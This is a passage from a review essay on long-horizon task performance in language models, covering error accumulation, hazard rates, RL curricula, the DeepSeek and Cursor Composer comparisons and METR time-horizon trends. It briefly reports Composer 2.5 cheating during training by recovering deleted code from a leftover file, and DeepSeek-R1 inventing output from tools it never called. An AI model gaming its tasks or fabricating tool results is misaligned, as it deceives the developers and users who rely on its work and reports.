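Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from long tasks in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They compared models that write long chains of thought with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles that get longer with more pieces. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.

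On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning delays the collapse but does not remove the fundamental limitations.

Sinha and colleagues disagree. They argue that the models evidently knew the correct plan, since they followed it for many steps before failing, and that the failure was one of execution. Arithmetic makes this plausible. A Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. With a constant accuracy of 99.9% per move, a model would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. Plotted against the number of disks, these success rates would look like a sudden loss of ability, even though the chance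 of a mistake was the same on every move.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus with a human co-author, raises other objections. It argues that the models faced limits on how much they could write, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The last point is clearly right about the Tower of Hanoi, where the solution is long but each move follows a simple rule.

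Although these objections explain the collapse, a model that knows a procedure but can't follow it for a thousand moves still has a serious limitation, whether or not one calls it a failure of reasoning. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) also report a steep decline on tasks that require exact tracking of a changing state. Accuracy was 78% after 10 steps, 34% after 30 and below 10% after 50. If the error rate had stayed the same as in the first 10 steps, accuracy would have been 47% after 30 steps and 29% after 50, so a constant error rate can't account for the whole decline.

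Sinha and colleagues seem to explain better why the collapse looks so sudden, and GPT-5's 2,176 additions are hard to reconcile with a low fixed limit on reasoning models. But execution is more fragile than the simple formula suggests. Guo and colleagues recommend giving this kind of work to a tool. An agent with a computer can do that, for example by writing a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi.

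### Does the error rate stay constant?

METR's data at first appeared to support a constant error rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fits the data about as well as METR's curve, with one parameter instead of two. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

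Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People, by contrast, succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would have reduced their success to about 6% by then. People may be better at correcting their own mistakes, although combining the results of more and less skilled people could produce the same pattern.

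In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of human length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ)

The parameter *λ* sets the typical length. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. Whether the rate is constant or falling matters most for work that has to be very reliable. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, a constant rate gives a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes, but a *k* of 0.6 gives about 30 seconds. Ord considers all estimates of 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

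Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate within every task is constant or rises, so the curve doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose half the tasks have a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half a 10% risk. The average risk on the first step is 5.5%. After 50 steps, the agent has failed almost all the hard tasks, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 1.1%, even though the risk within each task hasn't changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

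Zhao then tested directly whether steps become harder when they belong to a longer task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, did a series of small calculations, each using the previous result. The 24 steps of the short version were identical to the first 24 steps of a 48-step version. In 800 runs of each, the model got those 24 steps right 697 times in the short version and 573 times in the long one. Zhao also tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on versions of 48 and 96 steps. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer version.

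A small change to the prompt caused much of this decline. The longer version had longer lists of numbers, which added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B but accounted for most of its lost accuracy, and for about half of gpt-oss-20b's. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the long version as a separate task, with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. This suggests that breaking a long task into parts could help, if something checks the result of each part before the next one begins.

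Past errors can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao's comparison covers the same early steps in both versions. Thinking may therefore protect a model from the effects of its earlier wrong answers but not from the effects of length. Neither of Zhao's models worked as an agent with tools, so the effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary agent work. Zhao also reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that failures become rarer as a task goes on. But that analysis assumes that the early steps of long tasks are no harder than those of short ones, which the experiment shows can be wrong.

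### The value of correcting mistakes

The formula also assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, so it underestimates agents that can notice and repair their errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the task length it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, if we ignore the extra steps needed for repairs.

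Sinha and colleagues' addition task leaves little room for recovering from mistakes. The model receives no sign that its total is wrong, and a run counts as a failure after one mistake even if the model later returns to the right total. An agent working on software gets more help, because a failed test shows that something is wrong.

Asking a model to check itself is not always enough. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the total at every turn, Gemma 3 improved at first but used up its context window much sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Training might work better than instructions, and Sinha and colleagues say that training on a specific task could change their results.

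Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, measured correction separately from task length. They gave ten models a chain of Python tasks, each extending or reorganising the same program. If the program failed its tests, the model had one chance to fix it. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered from failures most often. But across all ten models, the two abilities were only partly correlated, and some smaller models recovered well without completing especially long chains.

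Good recovery therefore doesn't seem to require a very large model. It doesn't guarantee success on long tasks either, perhaps because some models that recover well also make more mistakes. The limit of one correction may also have affected the results. Many coding agents can run tests repeatedly, so a model that needs three attempts to fix a bug could do better in practice than it did here.

### Failures in more realistic tasks

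Something like self-conditioning also appears in the failures of ordinary agents. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text. These figures are rough, since an agent that keeps rewording the same useless search may be copying its earlier behaviour or may be unable to find a better approach.

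*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied failures more systematically. Its benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers made tasks longer by inserting steps that the agent couldn't skip or by joining several tasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Success tended to decline gradually at first and then drop sharply, at a different point in each domain. A constant error rate would have produced the largest drops at the beginning. The result fits a rising error rate better, but the added steps may also have been harder than the original ones.

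A language model then sorted the failures into seven types, and its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 40 runs. Planning errors, forgotten instructions and memory limits accounted for a substantial share of the failures. In one example, an agent set a filter to show only new products and, after a long search, put a renewed one in the basket. The instruction was still in its context window, so a larger window wouldn't have helped. Other agents repeatedly clicked the same broken element, which looks more like the self-conditioning in the addition task.

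Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. They may be right, but their experiment doesn't test this, because it mainly compares GPT-5-mini with Claude 4 Sonnet, which come from different developers, and includes no series of models that differ mainly in size. HORIZON does show that the addition task leaves out planning, an important source of failure. Sinha and colleagues gave their models a perfect plan, whereas an agent on a website has to make its own. Bigger models might plan better as well as execute more reliably, or planning might depend more on training.

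The *LongCoT* benchmark tests planning and execution together in a single long chain of thought. It has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each consists of many connected steps and can take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens to solve. Leading models could handle the individual steps, but when the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Developers have since released much stronger models.

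*LongCoT* attributes these failures to weaknesses in long-horizon reasoning, since each step is manageable on its own. But a model with 95.5% accuracy per step would complete 50 dependent steps only about 10% of the time. Scores this low could come from small execution errors alone, from bad planning, or from both. To find out which, researchers would need to measure accuracy at each step or give the models a correct plan, as Sinha and colleagues did.

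## Training on longer tasks: two controlled studies

The execution experiment compared models of different sizes, whose training may also have differed. Two other groups of researchers each kept a small model's size and design fixed and changed the tasks it practised on. In both studies, the trained models could finish longer tasks than before, but training directly on the longest tasks worked badly.

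### Rewards that come only at the end

Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so a model has to succeed by chance before it can learn from success. On long tasks it may hardly ever succeed. A model that gets 90% of steps right and can't repair its mistakes will complete about 35% of 10-step tasks but only 0.5% of 50-step tasks.

In GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts each task several times, and the attempts that score above the group's average become more likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. With 16 attempts per group, the model in the example above would almost always succeed at least once on a 10-step task, but only about 8% of its groups would include a success on a 50-step task. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) describes this problem in models learning to solve pictures of Sudoku puzzles. *Long-Horizon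 Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports an extreme case in which only about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training when the reward depended on the final outcome. A method that also used intermediate points raised this to about 95%.

Even when some attempts succeed, the score doesn't show which steps deserve the credit. If an agent makes 49 good moves and one fatal one, training makes all 50 less likely. Good moves should still appear more often in successes than in failures, so the method can work on average, but each update is noisy. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that this noise can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) gives a more cautious account, in which the noise also depends on other things, such as how varied the attempts are.

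### Changing only the length

Long tasks usually differ from short ones in more than length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (ICML 2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues built tasks that required the same decision rules and kind of reasoning but different numbers of actions. In Sudoku, they varied length by changing the number of empty cells. Emptier grids can also require cleverer deductions, so this isolates length only if the puzzles call for the same solving techniques. The other tasks were Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of each other's way, and navigating a shopping website. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, according to labindex's short entry on the study, *horizon length*.

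Increasing task length alone made training severely unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an automated summary of the study, describes steady improvement on shorter puzzles and a sudden collapse on longer ones, with 20 to 30 empty cells. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of both finding successes and assigning credit.

They then made the tasks effectively shorter, which they call horizon reduction. They either let the model take several actions in a turn, such as filling three cells at once, or divided the task into subgoals that a program can check, such as completing one 3 × 3 block of the Sudoku grid. Both methods made training more stable and improved results on long tasks. According to labindex, performance eventually collapsed when the researchers artificially lengthened the tasks again during training, which makes it more likely that length itself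 was the cause.

It is fairly clear why subgoals help, since the model gets a reward long before it finishes the puzzle. It is less clear why bundling actions helps. Filling three cells per turn reduces 30 decisions to 10, but if the model still gets each cell right 90% of the time, its chance of filling all 30 correctly is 4% either way. Bundling must therefore also improve accuracy or make learning easier. Perhaps the model works out related cells together or benefits from having fewer turns in its context.

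Before researchers applied this idea to language models, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* identified task length as the likely reason other kinds of reinforcement learning stopped improving, even when trained on datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual.

Kim and colleagues also found that models trained on shorter tasks could do longer ones. WisPaper gives the example of models trained on Sudokus with 20 to 30 empty cells that could solve puzzles with 45. It attributes this to greater accuracy on each move, which is plausible. A model that gets 98.5% of moves right would finish 64% of 30-move puzzles and 51% of 45-move ones, so it wouldn't need any special skill for long puzzles. The models had trouble when a puzzle required a solving technique they hadn't practised.

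Accuracy on short tasks doesn't always carry over to longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on correct examples of four-step tasks. It then completed all the four-step tasks, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. Even with a correct history, its accuracy after the fourth step was 68.8% on eight-step tasks and 50.4% on sixteen-step tasks. This result may differ from Kim and colleagues' because the model learned by copying correct actions instead of from its own attempts. The longer tasks also gave it more accumulated material to keep track of.

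### Making long problems out of short ones

Long problems are expensive to produce, so in *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built them by joining short ones from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The answer to each problem supplies a number in the next.

One of their examples links three problems. In the first, a babysitter who charges $12 an hour earns $10 for 50 minutes. The wallet in the second costs ten times that answer, and after several gifts its buyer still needs $5. The third uses that 5 as the number of pages in a letter that someone writes to two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. The model gets a reward only if the last answer is right. *R-Horizon* (2025) describes a similar way of joining existing problems.

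The main model was Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. Motwani and colleagues trained it for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. They compared this curriculum with other training that used the same amount of computation. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each version solved.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of five | Gradual curriculum |
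|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

The curriculum works partly because each stage prepares the model for the next. After training on chains of up to three, the model solved 15.6% of chains of four, up from 6.7%, although it hadn't trained on any. It therefore had more successes to learn from when it began training on them.

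Motwani and colleagues attribute the poor results of training only on chains of five to a lack of successes, but that may not be the whole explanation. They used 16 attempts per problem, and at a success rate of 3.6%, about 44% of problems would get at least one success if all were equally hard. When they mixed all five lengths from the start, accuracy on chains of two fell from 35.1% to 12.7%, even though the mix contained plenty of easy problems. Something else may have gone wrong in that run, and a better-tuned mix might come closer to the curriculum's results.

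Before training, the model did much worse on chains than its accuracy on single problems would predict. If mistakes were independent, 82.8% accuracy on one problem would give 68.5% on two, but the model scored only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of earlier results. In one failure, the untrained model correctly calculated that someone had paid $20, but then used 5 instead of 20 in the next problem. Changing the numbers in a problem may also make the problem itself harder, which could explain some of the gap.

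Such an extra skill does not seem necessary to explain Kim and colleagues' Sudoku results. This may be because a Sudoku grid shows the results of all earlier moves, while the mathematics model has to find the results of earlier steps in its own reasoning. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) supports Motwani and colleagues by reporting that models struggled to combine basic skills into long plans, but that a small amount of long-task data in pre-training helped.

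Motwani and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the curriculum. If the model makes *N* attempts per update and succeeds with probability *s*, the ratio of useful signal to noise grows in proportion to *N* × *s*. For a model that gets 90% of steps right, going from 10 steps to 50 makes *s* about 68 times smaller, so the model needs about 68 times as many attempts per update to keep the same ratio. With a curriculum, the model has already mastered the earlier steps and only has to learn the latest one. The number of attempts it needs then grows in proportion to length, which is fivefold in this example.

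The proof assumes that the model uses separate parameters for each step and doesn't forget what it learned earlier. Real models share parameters between steps, so the benefit may be smaller. *h1*, the version accepted at ICML 2026, says that the curriculum "could achieve" an exponential improvement, whereas the original says that it does.

Developers can easily build long chains from school problems, but they may have few long examples of other kinds of work. In another test, Motwani and colleagues halved the number of four-problem chains and added more single problems. Accuracy on four-problem chains fell only slightly, from 16.6% to 16.1%, but training used 24% more tokens.

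### Gains on unfamiliar tasks

The curriculum also helped on some tasks that weren't chains of school problems. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, it raised accuracy from 5.1% to 10.5%, a gain of only about one and a half problems out of 30. Ordinary training on single problems reached 6.9%. On propositional logic, the curriculum raised accuracy from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. The curriculum's score on questions about long documents rose only slightly, from 35.0% to 37.9%, and its geometry score fell from 3.7% to 2.6%.

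Results on other models were mixed. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 11.8% to 35.3% on chains of two, gaining about as many percentage points as the main model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on harder mathematics, improved from 26.0% to 31.4% on chains of four, but ordinary training had already reached 29.0%. Motwani and colleagues think more tuning and computation would increase the gain.

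These comparisons are good evidence that training can lengthen the tasks a model completes, because the number of parameters and the design stay the same. They don't show how much training contributed to the progress of commercial models, which are far larger. The tasks are also partly artificial. The longest chains Motwani and colleagues tested had eight problems, and their best model still failed almost 98% of them. By comparison, agents in SWE-Marathon typically take more than 2,000 steps.

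### Longer practice for agents that use tools

Other studies from 2026 have varied the length of training runs for agents, and longer runs don't always improve results. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), allowing a 7-billion-parameter model up to 50 turns per attempt improved its results on AppWorld, where tasks involve several apps. The same change worsened its results on BFCL, another test of tool use, and made training unstable. The best limit seems to depend on how many turns the tasks need.

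An agent also needs a large enough context budget to finish its task. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes an agent that searches for information over many steps. With too small a budget, a run can end before the agent has gathered enough evidence or answered, so the researchers gave it a larger one. A run that ends without an answer gives the model little to learn from, even if the search was good.

Training on longer examples can make an agent more persistent, which can hurt its performance on easier tasks. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), researchers trained agents for command-line work on example runs with different maximum lengths, from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The longest examples helped most on tasks that required recovery from errors. On easier tasks, the agent trained on them often wrote a working script, noticed a small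 formatting problem and broke the script while trying to fix it. On one such task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts, compared with five of eight for an agent trained on runs of up to 8,000 tokens. Eight attempts are too few to establish the size of the difference, but the failed runs make persistence a plausible explanation.

Several groups have increased length gradually, as Motwani and colleagues did. *Long-MDR* (2026) first trained a research agent with a fixed limit of 75 turns. Early results were close to those with a limit of 25 but later got worse, so the team started with a smaller limit and raised it in stages. *KLong* (2026) trained an agent for tasks too long for the model's context window by splitting long example runs into pieces, then extending the time limit in stages during reinforcement learning. The agent substantially outperformed strong alternatives, but comparisons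 with other agents can't isolate the effect of longer practice.

### Does training create ability or bring it out?

Researchers use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, to test whether training gave a model a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. If training raises a model's success rate on a task from 1% to 50%, it may only have made the model more reliable, since the model could already do the task occasionally. If the original model never succeeds, however often it tries, but the trained model does, training seems to have added something new.

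In mathematics, most evidence has suggested that training makes models more reliable rather than giving them new abilities. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that the original model catches up with the trained one when both get enough attempts. Motwani and colleagues found the same for ordinary training on single problems. But on chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the model trained with their curriculum stayed well ahead even with 128 attempts. Motwani and colleagues conclude that it learned new abilities.

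But pass@*k* is a weaker test of new ability when tasks are long. A model that picks the right step 80% of the time has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of getting 50 steps right, so it will almost certainly fail all 128 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about 8% of the time, and almost certainly at least once in 128 attempts. It would seem to have gained a new ability, even though the original model already chose the right step most of the time.

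Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found something similar in agents. Their trained agents also beat the original models over many attempts. On command-line tasks, the original model assigned nearly as high a probability to the trained model's individual actions as to its own, but it was far less likely than the trained model to produce the trained model's complete successful runs. Training seems to have made the model better at combining steps it could already take.

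Training didn't improve individual steps on average. Zhu and colleagues put the trained and original versions of Qwen3-4B in identical situations and scored their next actions. The trained version's action scored higher in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. After the researchers inserted a mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from the same mistakes, the trained version completed 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original. Much of the benefit of training therefore came from recovering from errors, and this benefit shrank or disappeared when the agents had few turns. Varying the turn limit during training improved results at both short and long limits.

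Zhai and colleagues argue more strongly that training creates new ability. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions that need two searches, the second of which depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. That difference could easily be chance, since on mathematics problems, where training had no overall effect, the model still gained three and lost three. The comparison with imitation is firmer. A version trained to copy expert solutions to the same training problems solved only 73 of the questions. It missed nine that the reinforcement-learning version solved, and solved just one that the other missed. But Zhai and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning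 mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already had, which seems closer to bringing out existing ability than to creating it.

Experiments that also control pre-training suggest that both sides can be right. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced real gains at 128 attempts only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the practice tasks were difficult but still within reach. A curriculum can keep tasks in that range as the model improves, but the model must already be able to do the first ones.

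## Models that share a base and differ in training

The two controlled studies trained small models on puzzles, a shopping website and school mathematics. Much larger models allow a similar comparison when a developer trains the same base in two ways and releases both. Both models then have the same number of parameters and layers, so these can't explain why one does better. The cause must be the later training, the amount each model writes before it acts, or the harness, if that changed too.

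Comparing two models that share a base gives weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because developers change many things at once in the later training and mostly release the versions that worked.

### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) on the same base model, which has about 670 billion parameters. For R1, it added reinforcement learning, mainly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and competitive programming. R1 learned to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek also trained V3 after pre-training, partly on examples from an early reasoning model, so V3 does not show how the base model performs without further training.

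METR measured both models in June 2025, along with updated versions of each.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty interval | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.5 minutes | 8.8–34.7 | 3.9 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.9 minutes | 13.7–50.6 | 4.3 minutes |
| V3, March 2025 version | 23.1 minutes | 11.0–41.8 | 5.3 minutes |
| R1, May 2025 version | 31.2 minutes | 13.0–63.9 | 3.8 minutes |

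R1's 50% horizon was 46% longer than V3's. That is about half a doubling, or less than four months of progress at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. The gain was smaller on an earlier set of 76 tasks, for which METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives slightly over 35 minutes for R1 and slightly under 33 for V3. The report calls this result surprising because the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1-preview was much larger.

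The two models' intervals overlap a good deal, but they probably exaggerate the uncertainty about the difference, because both models attempted the same tasks and an unusually hard set would have lowered both horizons. The 80% horizons cast more doubt on the benefit of reasoning training. R1's was barely longer than V3's, and the May version of R1 had a shorter 80% horizon than the March version of V3.

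R1 also had a budget of 8 million tokens per run, four times V3's. METR didn't expect a larger budget to help V3 much, but if it would have helped, even less of the gain was due to training.

R1's failures may explain why it gained so little. It sometimes invented output from tools it hadn't called, or sent several commands when the instructions asked for one. It also kept trying to debug its own broken code when starting again might have worked better. V3 instead tended to repeat the same failing action very many times. METR suspected that even basic training for agent work would have helped both models considerably.

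R1 did improve a great deal on problems like those in its training, beating V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, two tests of self-contained programming problems. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model repairs bugs in real projects, it beat V3 by only 7 points. Motwani and colleagues similarly found, on a small scale, that extra practice on single problems hardly improved results on chains of them. Evidently, using reinforcement learning to make a model better at hard, short tasks isn't enough to let it finish longer ones.

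The 2025 updates in the table repeated the pattern, with a 35% gain at 50% success. The comparison is harder to repeat with newer models because DeepSeek V3.1, released in August 2025, combines both approaches in one model that can answer with or without a chain of thought, and it also had more training in using tools.

### Composer and its open base

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trains its Composer models for the kind of work that R1's training included little of. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August, according to Cursor (2026).

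Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the base of Composer 2. Moonshot confirmed this in a message that Willison (2026) reproduces. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

Cursor first continued the pre-training, mostly on code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks inside a close copy of its own product, with the same tools that customers' agents have. In the later stages, Cursor chose more tasks that took many turns or a lot of reasoning.

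During training, the model also wrote its own compaction summaries, several of them if the task was hard. The final score applied to everything the model had written, including the summaries, so training made the model less likely to write summaries that lost important details. Cursor found that this training produced fewer errors than asking for summaries with a separate prompt.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed. SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug repair in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests command-line work. The last column comes from a later comparison by Cursor.

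| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | not stated | 61.3 | newer version of test |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, though the two models are the same size. On bug repair, it leads by 8.6 points when Kimi K2.5 is run in Cursor's harness but by only 0.7 against the score Moonshot reported, and Cursor calls the two models similar on this test. Part of what Composer 2 learned was probably how to use Cursor's tools. On Terminal-Bench, it leads by almost 11 points even against Moonshot's reported score.

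Of the tests, CursorBench has the longest and vaguest tasks. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public bug-repair tests, and the median request is only 390 characters long. In one task, a user complains that a program reports failure after three attempts even though two of them succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with the logs and ignore unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in the tool that converts the code before it runs.

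Composer 2 may have done best on these tasks because they were familiar, rather than because training helps most on long tasks. Cursor took the tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions and designed the training to resemble such sessions. The test is private, and nobody has published a time horizon for a Composer model, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The extra pre-training also explains some of the improvement. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted Cursor's code before reinforcement learning, the higher it scored afterwards. This makes two of the explanations harder to separate, because extra parameters are also supposed to help mainly by letting a model store more knowledge.

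### More training on the same base

Two other comparisons within the Composer series keep the base fixed and increase the training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Composer 1.5 started from the same pre-trained model as Composer 1 and had 20 times as much reinforcement learning. It scored between 6 and 9 points higher on the three tests. It also wrote a chain of thought and summarised its own work, so the extra reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gain.

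Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2 but was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. For some of these tasks, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to rewrite it so that the original tests passed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes a method for correcting individual steps, since a final score gives little information about any single step. If the model tried to use a nonexistent tool, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and recorded how the model's choice of words changed. It then trained the model to make the same choice without the reminder, applying this correction only to the faulty turn.

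More training also led to more cheating. In one task, Composer 2.5 found a leftover file from a type checker and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor detected such cases with monitoring tools. Outside results suggest that the improvement was still real. The Batch's *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, close to GPT-5.5's 65 and Claude Opus 4.7's 67 at high settings.

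Cursor chose the base for Composer 2 by comparing three open models on their knowledge of code, their ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It ignored their scores as agents because "agentic and long-horizon capabilities can drastically change during the RL stage". Cursor therefore treated success at long tasks as something it could add through further training.

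Cursor may still consider size important. All three candidates were very large, and The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that the company's next model is about as big as the leading closed ones. Cursor is training it with ten to twenty times as much computation as its earlier models. It is also training it from scratch, so the series of comparisons on a shared base ends with the earlier models.

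### Did reinforcement learning speed up the trend?

If training for reasoning lengthens the tasks that models can finish, time horizons should have grown faster once developers adopted it. OpenAI's models fit this prediction well. In METR's June 2025 data, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, a doubling time of 18 months. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. By April 2025, o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes, ten times GPT-4o's, a doubling time of a little over three months.

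Anthropic's models fit this pattern less well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 18 minutes in June 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale. The October version reached 29 minutes, more than o1-preview's 22 or R1's 27, without writing a long chain of thought before each action. Anthropic may have used reinforcement learning on agent work, which would fit the Composer results, but it hasn't published how it trained these models. Either way, some of the faster growth didn't depend on reasoning models like OpenAI's.

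In early 2026, some forecasters used the same argument to predict a slowdown. While reinforcement learning was a small part of training, expanding it added little to the total computation a developer used. If it uses 1% of that total, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9%. If it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Once reinforcement learning has reached that share, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's whole supply of computation, which had been growing three- or fourfold a year. Horizons had grown at nearly the same rate before 2024, doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The forecasters therefore expected growth to return to roughly that pace in late 2026 or 2027.

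Cursor seems to have reached this point early, because Composer 1.5 used more computation after pre-training than its base had used in pre-training. But in May 2026, METR still saw no evidence of the general slowdown in its results, and Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

This counts against the forecast, though not decisively. If growth started from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, nine months of doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 68 hours, and the slower pace would bring it to about 29. Faisal reports a level of roughly a working week, which lies between the two. The starting figure is also uncertain enough to account for the whole difference, and METR has changed its tasks since then. ErnestScribbler suggests a possible bias that outsiders can't test. If METR gave the harder tasks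 to stronger people, the recorded human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the true growth rate would differ from the measured one.

Continued fast growth might also come from AI itself, which now does part of the research at the companies that build it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress, though the evidence is not decisive. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can hardly check this. If AI is speeding up research this much, the boost from cheap reinforcement learning could have faded without visibly slowing the trend.

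### Other explanations for the faster growth

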